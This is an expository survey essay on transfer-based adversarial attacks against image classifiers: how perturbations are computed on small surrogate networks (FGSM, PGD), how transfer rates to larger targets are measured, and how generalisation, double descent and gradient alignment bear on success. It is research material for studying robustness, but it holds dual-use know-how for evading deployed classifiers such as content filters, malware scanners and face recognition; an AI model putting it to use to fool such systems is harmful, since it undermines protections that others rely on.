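# Small Surrogate Networks, Generalisation and the Transfer of Adversarial Examples to Larger Networks

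## How a transfer attack works, and why the surrogate's size might matter

An adversarial example is an input, most often a photograph, that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine-learning system misclassifies it. To a person, the altered photograph usually looks the same as the original. Finding the right alteration is easiest with access to the system's inner workings, and companies that run image filters, malware scanners or face recognition rarely allow outsiders this access. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains or downloads another neural network for the same task, called the surrogate, and works out the alteration on that. The attacker then submits the altered image to the network they want to fool, called the target.

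Transfer attacks often fail, and one possible explanation is that the surrogate is too small. A small network tends to make more mistakes than a large one on data outside its training set, so some of the weaknesses an attacker finds in it may not exist in the target. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Adversarial examples made on very small, inaccurate surrogates do transfer poorly, but those made on moderately small, accurate surrogates often transfer better than those made on larger ones.

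### Computing the perturbation

A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters, usually written θ. It takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a score for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. A loss function, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small over many examples, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to make the loss large.

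Both jobs rely on gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with that pixel's value. Anyone who has the parameters can calculate it with little compute.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a maximisation:

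maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in a permitted set

The usual permitted set contains every δ that changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the picture with a different one. When pixel values run from 0 to 255, as is common, ε is often 8 or 16. An adversarial perturbation is a δ that stays inside the limit and makes the network misclassify x + δ.

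The quickest way to find one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They treat the loss as if it were a straight line near x. Each pixel then contributes to the rise in loss separately, in proportion to its own gradient entry, and the best move is to shift every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

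This is the fast gradient sign method, or one-step attack. It works because small changes add up. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation moves the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves by more than ε. For logistic regression, one of the simplest linear classifiers, the formula is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate went from 1.6% to 99% at an ε of 0.25 on pixels that run from 0 to 1. (That is a big ε, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay readable.)

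Deep networks are not linear, so a gradient computed at x may be a poor guide a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that other attacks using only gradients would be unlikely to do much better.

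That conclusion holds for the network whose gradients the attacker has. A perturbation that is close to the worst possible for the surrogate can be only moderately effective against the target, and extra steps may make it transfer less well by fitting it to the surrogate's peculiarities. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared the one-step attack with an iterated one on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The iterated attack transferred better between most pairs of networks, but the one-step attack transferred better from VGG networks to ResNets and DenseNets. From VGG-13 to ResNet-101, for example, the one-step attack had a success rate of 14.8%, against 10.8% for the iterated attack.

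### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and runs PGD on it directly. In a query-based attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) divides query-based attacks into score-based attacks, which use the target's output probabilities, and decision-based attacks, which use only its top label. A limit on the number of queries constrains both. A strict transfer attack needs no queries because it computes every gradient on the surrogate. However, it is not guaranteed to succeed, a weakness that *Contract And Conquer* (2026) attributes to the known black-box methods in general.

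An attacker can combine queries and transfer by using queries to train the surrogate to copy the target's answers. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) contrasts this with training the surrogate on the attacker's own data, where the attacker relies partly on luck.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small fully connected networks on each. Perturbations computed on one network caused errors on 26.2% of test images in a network with different layer sizes trained on the same half, and on 5.9% in a network trained on the other half. All three networks misclassified about 2% of unperturbed images, so the effect on the network trained on the other half was slight. Enlarging the perturbations from a standard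 deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the two rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size gave under 3%.

The initial figures were low partly because Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that altered the label, which leaves an image only just on the wrong side of the surrogate's boundary. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that perturbations are more likely to transfer when they make the surrogate confidently wrong. Maximising the loss within a fixed ε produces such perturbations.

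Demontis and colleagues describe an attacker who has neither the target's training data nor its model type, and who trains a surrogate on a substitute dataset, ideally collected from the same source. Such an attacker might choose a small surrogate because data and computing power are limited, or because the target's size is unknown and so cannot be matched. A small surrogate also needs less computation during the attack, because every step of PGD requires a pass through it.

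Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this situation in *Defense That Attacks*. Their surrogates were small members of four families of image network (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny), and their targets were larger networks from the same and other families. When surrogates and targets both had ordinary training and ε was 16, the targets classified only 32.88% of the perturbed ImageNet images correctly, averaged over 32 surrogate-target pairs. So surrogates that are small by current standards, but competently trained on the full dataset, can considerably reduce the accuracy of larger networks. It is harder to tell how much of the 67% error rate the attack caused, because Awad and colleagues did not first remove images that the targets already misclassified.

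### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate is the share of inputs perturbed using the surrogate that the target misclassifies. If the target already misclassifies some unperturbed images, it will still misclassify many of them after perturbation, and these errors count as successes unless the experimenter excludes those images first.

The results of Wu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, show how much this can matter. They used LeNet, a small early design that classified 76.9% of test images correctly, alongside ResNet-20 at 92.4% and a DenseNet at 94.2%. LeNet therefore got 23.1% of images wrong with no attack. They describe filtering their ImageNet images but mention no such step for CIFAR-10. The last column below is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the target's ordinary error rate from the reported rate and dividing by the share of images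 the target got right. This assumes that every image the target already misclassified stayed misclassified.

| Surrogate | Target | Target's error before the attack | Reported success, one-step attack | Estimated rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | ResNet-20 | 7.6% | 29.0% | 23% |
| LeNet | DenseNet | 5.8% | 28.7% | 24% |
| ResNet-20 | LeNet | 23.1% | 25.4% | 3% |
| DenseNet | LeNet | 23.1% | 26.0% | 4% |
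| ResNet-20 | DenseNet | 5.8% | 71.6% | 70% |

On the reported figures, LeNet looks about as bad a surrogate as it is a target, but the corrected figures differ between the two cases. As a surrogate against the DenseNet, LeNet reaches 24%, compared with 70% for ResNet-20, which fits the idea that an inaccurate surrogate transfers badly. But the accurate surrogates have almost no effect on LeNet as a target, and poor generalisation by those surrogates cannot explain that. A mismatch between the two networks seems to hurt transfer whichever one is inaccurate.

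Subtracting a classifier's error rate without an attack from its error rate under attack gives only a rough measure of transfer, because perturbations can also correct mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues trained a linear MNIST classifier, deliberately weakened by a heavy penalty on its weights, that misclassified 21.2% of its training images. Random noise lowered the error rate to 18.3%, so some wrong answers evidently became right. Perturbations computed on a network with two hidden layers gave an error rate of 21.1%, which is no higher than the rate without an attack and so isn't evidence of transfer on a fifth of the images.

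Filtering the inputs first is safer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, kept only images that all five of their networks classified correctly, because testing transfer on an image the networks cannot classify anyway means little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) follows the same rule with 500 inputs. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, require only that the target network classified the image correctly before the attack, so each target has its own set of images. The stricter rule tests every pair of networks on the same images, but if one network is very weak, the remaining images are probably unusually easy.

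The denominator can also depend on the surrogate. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports the share of examples successful against the surrogate that also succeed against the target. Suppose a perturbation method works on the surrogate for 600 out of 1,000 images, and 300 of those 600 also fool the target. The rate is 50% by this measure. Counted over all 1,000 images, it is at least 30%, and higher if some perturbations that failed on the surrogate work on the target. The two measures differ most when the surrogate is hard to attack.

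Even a carefully filtered rate depends on which surrogate the attacker has. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of faked faces and tested every ordered pair. The average success rate across surrogates was 7.21% under one attack and 19.52% under another. When they took the best result for each image over both attacks and a pool of surrogates that excluded close relatives of the target, the rate was 64.48%. No real attacker could pick the best surrogate for each image in advance, so 64.48% is an upper bound for that pool, but it shows that an average over surrogates is a poor guide to what the better ones can do.

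### The explanation under test

The claim that small surrogates transfer badly because they generalise badly breaks down into four steps.

1. Small surrogates have higher test error than large networks. Test error is the share of unseen, unperturbed inputs that a network misclassifies.
2. Because of this, their loss gradients align less with the target's, meaning that for the same image the two gradients point in more different directions.
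3. A perturbation that follows the surrogate's gradient therefore raises the target's loss by less, and fewer images end up with a wrong label.
4. A larger target widens the shortfall, because it is more accurate still and so has even less in common with the surrogate.

Wu and colleagues give a version of the reasoning behind the middle steps. They argue that accurate networks should have similar decision boundaries because all of them approximate the true one, whereas an inaccurate network's boundaries must lie elsewhere. They suggest that LeNet is such a weak surrogate probably because of its low accuracy. *NetGuise* (2026) reports a similar pattern in disguising internet traffic from a censor's classifiers. Perturbations computed on UniNet, the surrogate with the higher capacity (roughly, the ability to fit more complicated functions), transferred more strongly and more consistently. Those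 computed on the simpler FastFlow did poorly against more expressive targets. There were only two surrogates, and they differed in design, so capacity is one of several possible reasons for the result.

Each step is open to challenge. The first depends on whether "generalise" means having a low test error or a small generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. A network that performs badly on both training and test data can still have a small gap.

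Low test error in both models is evidently not enough to guarantee that their gradients align or that adversarial examples transfer between them. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) examined the hypothesis that adversarial examples transfer between any two models that are both accurate and easy to attack. They found conditions under which it holds, but they also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models.

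Gradient alignment does not fully determine how much damage a perturbation does. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were nearly perpendicular to one another, yet between 61% and 95% of perturbed images transferred from one network to another, though with fairly large perturbations. Alignment also can't explain why transfer between two networks differs by direction, since the angle between their gradients is the same either way. In the ImageNet tests by Wu and colleagues, the one-step attack succeeded on 47.6% of images from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 but on only 19.1% in the other direction. Demontis and colleagues point to the size of the target's gradients, which varies between targets, as another factor.

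As for the last step, a large target might resist attack for reasons unrelated to the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues observed that increasing a network's capacity improved its resistance to transferred attacks, as did training it on stronger perturbations. If large targets are harder to attack from any surrogate, small surrogates will do worse against them than against small targets, but so will large surrogates.

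Some direct evidence also favours smaller surrogates. When Wu and colleagues attacked a VGG-19 network from a range of ImageNet surrogates, the most effective ones had low test error and few parameters. Demontis and colleagues conclude that less complex models typically make better surrogates. They argue that the loss of a complex model tends to be irregular, so an attack can settle on a peak that exists only in that model. Both findings suggest that attacks can transfer poorly if the surrogate is too small to fit the task or larger than it needs to be.

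Deciding between these accounts takes several kinds of evidence. Training networks of many sizes on the same data can test the claim about test error, but it doesn't measure transfer, because it involves no attack. Theory can predict how alignment and loss change when a surrogate has learned too little or too much, provided its simplifying assumptions hold for real networks. Comparing large and small surrogates does measure transfer, but the surrogates usually differ in more than size. Mamede and colleagues found that sharing the target's exact architecture raised one attack's success rate by about 22 percentage points, easily enough to hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one. Testing the same surrogate against targets of different sizes can show whether large targets are harder to attack in general.

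Experiments that keep the surrogate's architecture fixed and vary how well it generalises, for instance by changing its training data, come closest to testing cause and effect. Small surrogates trained on the target's outputs, or compressed from the target, separate the effect of size from that of disagreement with the target. If their adversarial examples transfer well, small size alone is not the obstacle. Attacks on recent large networks and commercial services are the best guide to whether any of this matters in practice, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because outsiders can seldom find out the target's size, test error or defences.

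## Do small networks generalise worse?

Within a single design, making a network wider usually lowers its error on new images, even once it is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. In that sense small networks generalise worse, with some exceptions. But "generalise worse" has a second meaning, under which the smallest networks often do best.

### Test error and the generalisation gap

These invented figures show how test error can disagree with the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error:

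| Network | Training error | Test error | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 28% | 30% | 2 points |
| Medium | 0% | 12% | 12 points |
| Large | 0% | 7% | 7 points |

The very small network has the highest test error and the smallest gap between training and test error. It underfits, meaning that it can't learn even its training images, and it does about equally badly on new ones. Classical statistics predicts this. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) explains that a model with far fewer parameters than training examples should have a training error close to its test error. More training images would barely help such a network, but they might help the medium one a good deal.

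The medium and large networks make no training errors, so for them the gap and the test error are the same number.

Wu and colleagues argue that an inaccurate network's decision boundaries lie in the wrong places. The explanation for failed transfer relies on this argument, so it depends on test error. A network that misclassifies 30% of new images is inaccurate, however small the gap between its training and test error.

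### Bias, variance and the shape of the error curve

Imagine training the same design many times, each time on a fresh sample of images and from a new random initialisation. For an input x, let f(x) be the correct output, f̂(x) the output of one trained network, and f̄(x) the average output of all of them. If error means squared difference and the labels contain no mistakes, then

average error at x = (f̄(x) − f(x))² + average of (f̂(x) − f̄(x))²

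The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over training runs, typically because no network of that design can represent the right function. The second is the variance, which measures how much the results differ between training runs. Mislabelled data would add a third term that no network can remove. The formula is not exact for the share of misclassified images, because a wrong score matters there only if it changes the top label, but bias and variance both still contribute to the error.

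An under-parameterised network has too little capacity to fit its training data almost perfectly. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) describes such models as having high bias and low variance. In the textbook account, bias falls and variance rises as capacity grows, so test error follows a U-shaped curve. It falls while the model is learning real structure and rises once the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training data. If this account were complete, large networks would generalise worse than moderately small ones.

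Belkin and colleagues showed that the U is only the left-hand part of a longer curve. They call the size at which a model is first able to fit every training example the interpolation threshold. Test error tends to peak there and then falls again as the model grows, a pattern known as double descent.

Belkin and colleagues' clearest demonstration used random Fourier features, a simple model equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Training changes only the N weights of the second layer. They trained the model on 10,000 MNIST digits at increasing values of N. Test error fell at first, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model was useless as a classifier. As N increased further, the error dropped rapidly and ended up below its earlier minimum.

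This is probably because a model at the threshold has roughly one setting of its weights that fits all the data, and that setting may give a contorted function. A larger model has many settings that fit, and the usual training methods tend to find one with small weights, which gives a smoother function. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting curves to ten points. The size of the fitted weights, suitably scaled, was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

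In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) also found that averaging several networks helps a lot near the threshold. Averaging cancels errors that vary between networks but not errors they share, so this suggests that variance causes the peak. The shape of the test error curve can't establish that by itself. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that test error and bias can fall while variance is still slowly rising, and recommends measuring bias and variance directly.

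### Experiments with networks of increasing size

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) reported an early experiment that contradicted the textbook curve. The networks had one hidden layer and trained on 50,000 MNIST images and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, all shrunk to 100 pixels, without explicit regularisation such as a penalty on large weights. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet test error kept falling as the networks grew beyond that size.

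A small network might do worse because it can't represent the right function, or because training doesn't find it. To separate these, the three researchers trained a tiny network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and changed every label in the dataset to match its predictions, so that a network of that size could represent the labels perfectly. They then trained networks of many sizes on 2,000 of the relabelled images. As size increased, test error kept falling even after training error had reached zero. So at least some of the small networks' disadvantage came from what they learned from limited data. Making 5% of the labels random did not reverse the trend.

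Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained networks over a much wider range of sizes, from 8 to 32,768 hidden units, doubling each time. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also trained ResNet18, a standard image network, at 11 widths on CIFAR-10. In the simpler networks, 128 units were enough for zero training error on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Networks well beyond that size had lower test error, and the ResNets behaved in the same way.

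*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these surveys, compared 2,160 fully connected networks that differed in width, depth, optimiser and other settings but had all reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. The network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that fitted the data. Its training loss was also many orders of magnitude higher than that of some networks that generalised worse, so poor fit to the training data can't explain why the smaller ones did badly.

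That comparison excludes all under-parameterised networks by design. A surrogate with 30% training error, for example, would not have qualified. The results from the 2,160 networks are therefore good evidence that networks only just large enough for the task generalise worse, in both senses, than much larger ones, but they are not evidence about networks too small for the task.

None of these three studies reported the peak that Belkin and colleagues found, possibly because the peak is narrow. Belkin and colleagues caution that an experimenter who skips the sizes where it occurs will wrongly conclude that bigger is always better. Doubling the width at each step could easily skip those sizes.

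Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width of ResNet18s and five-layer convolutional networks, and trained both for far longer than usual, with 4,000 passes through the data for the ResNets. On CIFAR-100, test error peaked near the threshold even with clean labels. On CIFAR-10, it only levelled off with clean labels, but peaked when they replaced some of the training labels with random ones. Test error fell as networks grew, both well below the threshold and well above it.

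### Why a parameter count is not enough

Belkin and colleagues offer a rule that, if it holds generally, would let an attacker judge whether a surrogate is under-parameterised by comparing its parameter count with the size of the dataset. A network should need about one parameter for every number it has to reproduce, and a label with ten possible classes counts as ten numbers. For their network trained on 4,000 MNIST images, the rule puts the threshold at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, which matches what they observed. For ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, it gives about a billion parameters. They infer that many ImageNet networks are still on the classical, U-shaped part of the test-error curve.

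But the rule can be wrong by a factor of more than 100. The 32-unit network that fitted 50,000 MNIST images in the 2014 experiments had 100 inputs and 10 outputs, so it had 32 × (100 + 10) = 3,520 weights. Under the rule, it would have needed 500,000. This is probably because Belkin and colleagues trained their networks to reproduce ten exact numbers per image, whereas zero training error only requires the correct label to have the highest score. The figure of a billion for ImageNet is therefore a rough guess at best.

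Comparing three well-known networks shows how little the raw numbers settle. The parameter counts are approximate and refer to the usual version of each.

| Network and dataset | Parameters | Parameters per training image | Parameters as a share of images × classes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 1.2 | 12% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 270,000 | 5.4 | 54% | 7.6% |
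| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25.6 million | 20 | 2% | about 24% |

ResNet-50 has the most spare capacity when measured by parameters per image, but the least by the rule of Belkin and colleagues, which puts it further from the threshold than LeNet. Neither ratio measures whether a network has fitted its training data.

Nakkiran and colleagues replace the parameter count with effective model complexity, which is the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit:

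effective model complexity = the largest n for which average training error on n examples is at most ε

If this number is well below the size of the actual training set, the network is under-parameterised. The paper sets ε to 0.1, which it describes as a heuristic choice, so a network with up to 10% training error counts as fitting its data.

By this standard ResNet-20 almost certainly fits CIFAR-10, because it misclassifies only 7.6% of test images and networks seldom do worse on their training images than on new ones. LeNet meets it only if its generalisation gap is more than 13 points, and ResNet-50 only if its gap is more than 14, so it is quite possible that both are under-parameterised. Both are right about three times in four, but ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 labels and LeNet among only ten, so an attacker could not tell whether a surrogate was any good just from knowing that it was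 under-parameterised.

Effective complexity also depends on how the network is trained, and longer training raises it. Noisy labels and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image) make the data harder to fit, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that both move the peak in test error towards larger networks. A heavy penalty on the weights, like the one Szegedy and colleagues used to weaken their linear classifier, lowers effective complexity without removing any parameters.

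### When a small network does as well or better

If "generalise" refers to the gap between training and test error, the claim that small networks generalise worse fails for the smallest networks, because underfitting keeps their gap small. If it refers to test error, the claim can fail in several other situations.

Test error can peak near the interpolation threshold, so a medium-sized network can do worse than a smaller one. An attacker is unlikely to run into this with a normally trained surrogate. Nakkiran and colleagues report that the peak often disappears if training stops when error on held-out data is lowest, although it survived in ResNets on CIFAR-100. The 2025 position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* treats this pattern, known as double descent, as largely irrelevant in practice, since researchers do not expect it under ordinary regularised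 training and it generally does not appear when they scale up language models or vision transformers (image networks built on the same architecture as language models). *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that the effect had been described some three decades before Belkin and colleagues' work and also appears in linear models.

These papers suggest that the peak deserves less weight. If anything, they strengthen the main finding of the width experiments, because without a peak there are fewer sizes at which a smaller network generalises better than a larger one. Adversarial training may be an exception, because when Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on perturbed inputs, error on perturbed test images showed a prominent peak even with clean labels.

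Scarce data makes the effect of size harder to predict. An attacker often has fewer images than the target's owner, and a smaller training set is easier to fit, so the threshold moves towards smaller networks. A surrogate that would underfit the full dataset may be at the threshold when trained on a fraction of it. Near the threshold, more data may not help. Nakkiran and colleagues found that four times as many CIFAR-10 images brought no improvement for a range of network sizes, and in machine translation some networks did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) reports the same effect in a far simpler model.

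A small surrogate isn't necessarily the better choice when data are scarce. In the 2014 experiments, larger networks had lower test error even with 2,000 training images. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) concludes that larger models usually perform better given plenty of well-labelled data, but describes the best size for small datasets as an open question.

Differences in design can also matter more than size. The five-layer convolutional network that Nakkiran and colleagues used has 1,558,026 parameters at its reference width and can exceed 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ResNet-20 reached 92.4% with about a sixth as many parameters. The width experiments hold the design fixed, so they don't show whether a small modern network generalises better than a large old one. Attackers often have to choose between such networks when they pick a surrogate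 from a public collection.

Finally, a small network can be trained by distillation, in which it learns from a larger network's outputs. These carry more information than the original labels because they include a score for every class. If distillation brings the small network's test error down to the large one's, the first step of the explanation fails for that pair. The experiment with relabelled images gives some reason to think this is possible, because it shows that a small network can do badly on a function it is able to represent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* also points out that networks beyond the threshold can be more compressible than smaller ones, so reproducing a large network's behaviour may take fewer parameters than that network has. Neither result guarantees that a particular small network will match the larger network it learns from.

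### From test error to transfer

None of these experiments tested transfer, so they support only the first step of the explanation, that small surrogates tend to have higher test error.

Test error limits how much two networks can disagree. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, LeNet misclassified 23.1% of CIFAR-10 test images and DenseNet misclassified 5.8%. The two networks must therefore give different labels to at least 17.3% of the images, the difference between the two rates. Both must also be right on at least 71.1%, which is what remains after subtracting both rates from 100%. Transfer attacks mainly target images that both networks classify correctly. The networks' test errors do not determine whether their loss gradients on those images point in similar directions.

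Novak and colleagues, who come closest to the question of perturbation, measured how much a network's output probabilities change, on average, when its input changes slightly in a random direction. They found that networks with a smaller generalisation gap tended to be less sensitive. They distinguish this from work on adversarial examples, which concerns very specific perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues compared transferred perturbations with random noise of the same size and found that the effects of the two can differ enormously.

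## What theory predicts for a surrogate that has learned too little or too much

To a first approximation, a surrogate contributes only the direction of its loss gradient to a transfer attack. That direction can be wrong because the surrogate has learned too little about the task or because it has learned chance patterns in its training sample. Both faults tend to raise test error, but not in proportion to how much they harm transfer, so a more accurate surrogate can have a worse gradient for the attack than a less accurate one.

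### How much a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss

Demontis and colleagues start by treating the target's loss as a straight line near the image x. Write g for the target's loss gradient at x, ĝ for the surrogate's gradient at the same image, and δ̂ for the perturbation that the attacker computes from ĝ. If δ̂ is small, then

target's loss at x + δ̂ ≈ target's loss at x + δ̂ · g

The dot product δ̂ · g multiplies the change in each pixel by the rate at which the target's loss changes with that pixel, then sums the products.

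The attacker can't see g, and so chooses δ̂ to raise the surrogate's loss instead. Suppose that the limit ε applies to the length of the whole perturbation (its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) and not to each pixel separately. The best choice is then to go the full distance in the direction of ĝ:

δ̂ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. Substituting this into the first formula gives

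rise in target's loss ≈ ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · R

with R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ · ‖g‖)

R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's parameters would have R = 1 and raise the target's loss by ε‖g‖, so R is the fraction of this white-box increase that a transferred perturbation achieves. The perturbation has no effect on the loss when the gradients are perpendicular (R = 0) and lowers it when R is negative.

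A given rise changes the label only if the image is close enough to the target's decision boundary. If the label changes after a rise of m, the attack succeeds when ε is greater than (m / ‖g‖) / R. A white-box attack would need a perturbation of length m / ‖g‖, so an attack using a surrogate with alignment R needs one 1/R times as long. For example, if a white-box attack needs only a twentieth of the permitted length, an alignment of 0.05 is enough. This may explain why Liu and colleagues found high transfer rates between ImageNet networks whose gradients were nearly perpendicular.

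Many different surrogates could also succeed against one target. Tramèr and colleagues prove that, for any gradient, up to 1/R² mutually perpendicular directions can all have alignment R with it, provided the input has at least that many dimensions. At an alignment of 0.2, the limit is 25 directions. When they searched for such directions on MNIST, they found an average of about 44 perpendicular perturbations per image that fooled a fully connected surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper target. With a convolutional surrogate and target, the averages were about 15 and 2.

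The straight-line approximation gets worse as perturbations grow. If the target's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error in the predicted loss is at most βε²/2 for a perturbation of size ε. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can still hold for larger perturbations when the target is linear or nearly linear, for instance because of a heavy penalty on its weights. For a deep network under a many-step attack, gradient alignment at the original image predicts transfer only roughly, since the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step.

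### Unequal transfer in the two directions

For two networks A and B with gradients g_A and g_B, the formula gives

A to B: ε · ‖g_B‖ · R

B to A: ε · ‖g_A‖ · R

R is the same in both expressions, so dividing one by the other cancels it and leaves ‖g_B‖ / ‖g_A‖. Under this formula, unequal transfer, such as Wu and colleagues found between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13, must come from a difference between the networks as targets.

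How easily the target is fooled depends on the ratio m / ‖g‖, so the length of its gradient alone can mislead. For example, multiplying every score of a linear classifier by ten changes no labels. With the loss that Demontis and colleagues use, it makes the gradient ten times as long and the required rise m ten times as large, so the classifier is no easier to fool. This is one reason Demontis and colleagues advise comparing gradient lengths only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Within one algorithm, they expect models with a heavier penalty on their weights to have shorter gradients and to resist attack better.

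With a limit on each pixel, the direction of transfer can matter even after allowing for gradient length. The attacker then uses only the signs of ĝ, and the fraction of the white-box effect that survives is

(sum of sign(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ) / (sum of |gᵢ|)

Transfer isn't symmetric when an attack limits the change to each pixel. Take two invented gradients, (10, −1) and (3, 4), whose cosine is 0.52. A perturbation computed from (10, −1) raises the first pixel and lowers the second. This changes the other network's loss by 3 − 4 = −1 per unit of ε, so the attack lowers the loss it was meant to raise. A perturbation computed from (3, 4) raises both pixels and increases the other network's loss by 9 per unit of ε, out of a possible 11. Most of the attacks described so far limit each pixel, so the cosine is only an approximate measure of how well they transfer.

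### An illustration with a missing feature and with noise

This example uses invented numbers to show how learning too little or too much affects alignment. The target is a linear classifier with weight 3 on one input feature, 4 on another, and 0 on the rest. Demontis and colleagues' loss is minus the correct label (+1 or −1) times the score, so its gradient has the same length as the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5.

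One surrogate can represent only the first feature. Its gradient lies entirely along that feature, so bias limits its alignment with the target to 3/5 = 0.6.

Another surrogate learns both weights correctly but also puts weight on inputs that the target ignores. Suppose these stray weights have a combined length of 12. They are perpendicular to the useful ones, so the surrogate's gradient has length √(5² + 12²) = 13, and its alignment is 25 / (5 × 13) = 5/13, or about 0.38. If the stray weights come from chance patterns in the training sample, this error is variance.

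Now let the attacker train several noisy surrogates on separate samples and average their gradients. The useful weights stay the same while the independent noise partly cancels, typically shrinking to 12/√k for k surrogates. The alignment becomes

5 / √(25 + 144/k)

| Surrogate | Alignment | Rise in target's loss at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Average of any number of copies of the above | 0.60 | 3.0 |
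| Both features plus noise | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| Average of four noisy surrogates | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| Average of nine noisy surrogates | 0.78 | 3.9 |
| The target itself | 1.00 | 5.0 |

Bias and variance both harm transfer, but averaging surrogates reduces only variance. With enough noisy surrogates, the alignment approaches 1, whereas averaging copies of the one-feature surrogate still leaves out the second feature. An attacker could correct this by adding a different kind of surrogate. For example, averaging one that has only the first weight with one that has only the second gives (1.5, 2), which points in exactly the target's direction. This works because the two surrogates have different biases, but small networks of the same design may well share the same bias.

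The example also shows that test error only loosely constrains alignment. Suppose the two useful features have a standard deviation of 1, while the inputs that attract stray weights have a standard deviation of only 0.1. All inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the target's labels are always correct. The one-feature surrogate then mislabels about 29.5% of new inputs, and the noisy one only about 7.5%. Each error rate is the angle between the surrogate's and the target's weights, divided by 180 degrees, after each weight is multiplied by the standard deviation of its input. Yet the one-feature surrogate has the better alignment, 0.60 against 0.38.

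Stray weights do little harm on ordinary inputs because those inputs vary little in the stray directions. A perturbation can move in any direction, and one computed on the noisy surrogate lies mostly in the stray ones. Photographs vary far less in fine, pixel-level patterns than in broad ones, so an image network could easily have errors of this kind that barely affect its test score. The second step of the explanation, from higher test error to worse alignment, is therefore not a general rule. The third step, from worse alignment to a smaller rise in loss, does hold for a fixed target and a small ε.

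### Loss variance

To measure instability in a surrogate, Demontis and colleagues use the variance of its loss at a given input when the training sample changes:

V(x, y) = average of L(x, y)² − (average of L(x, y))²

Both averages are over surrogates trained on different samples from the same source. A high V suggests that the peaks an attack finds would move if the surrogate were trained on a new sample, so the target may not have the same peaks.

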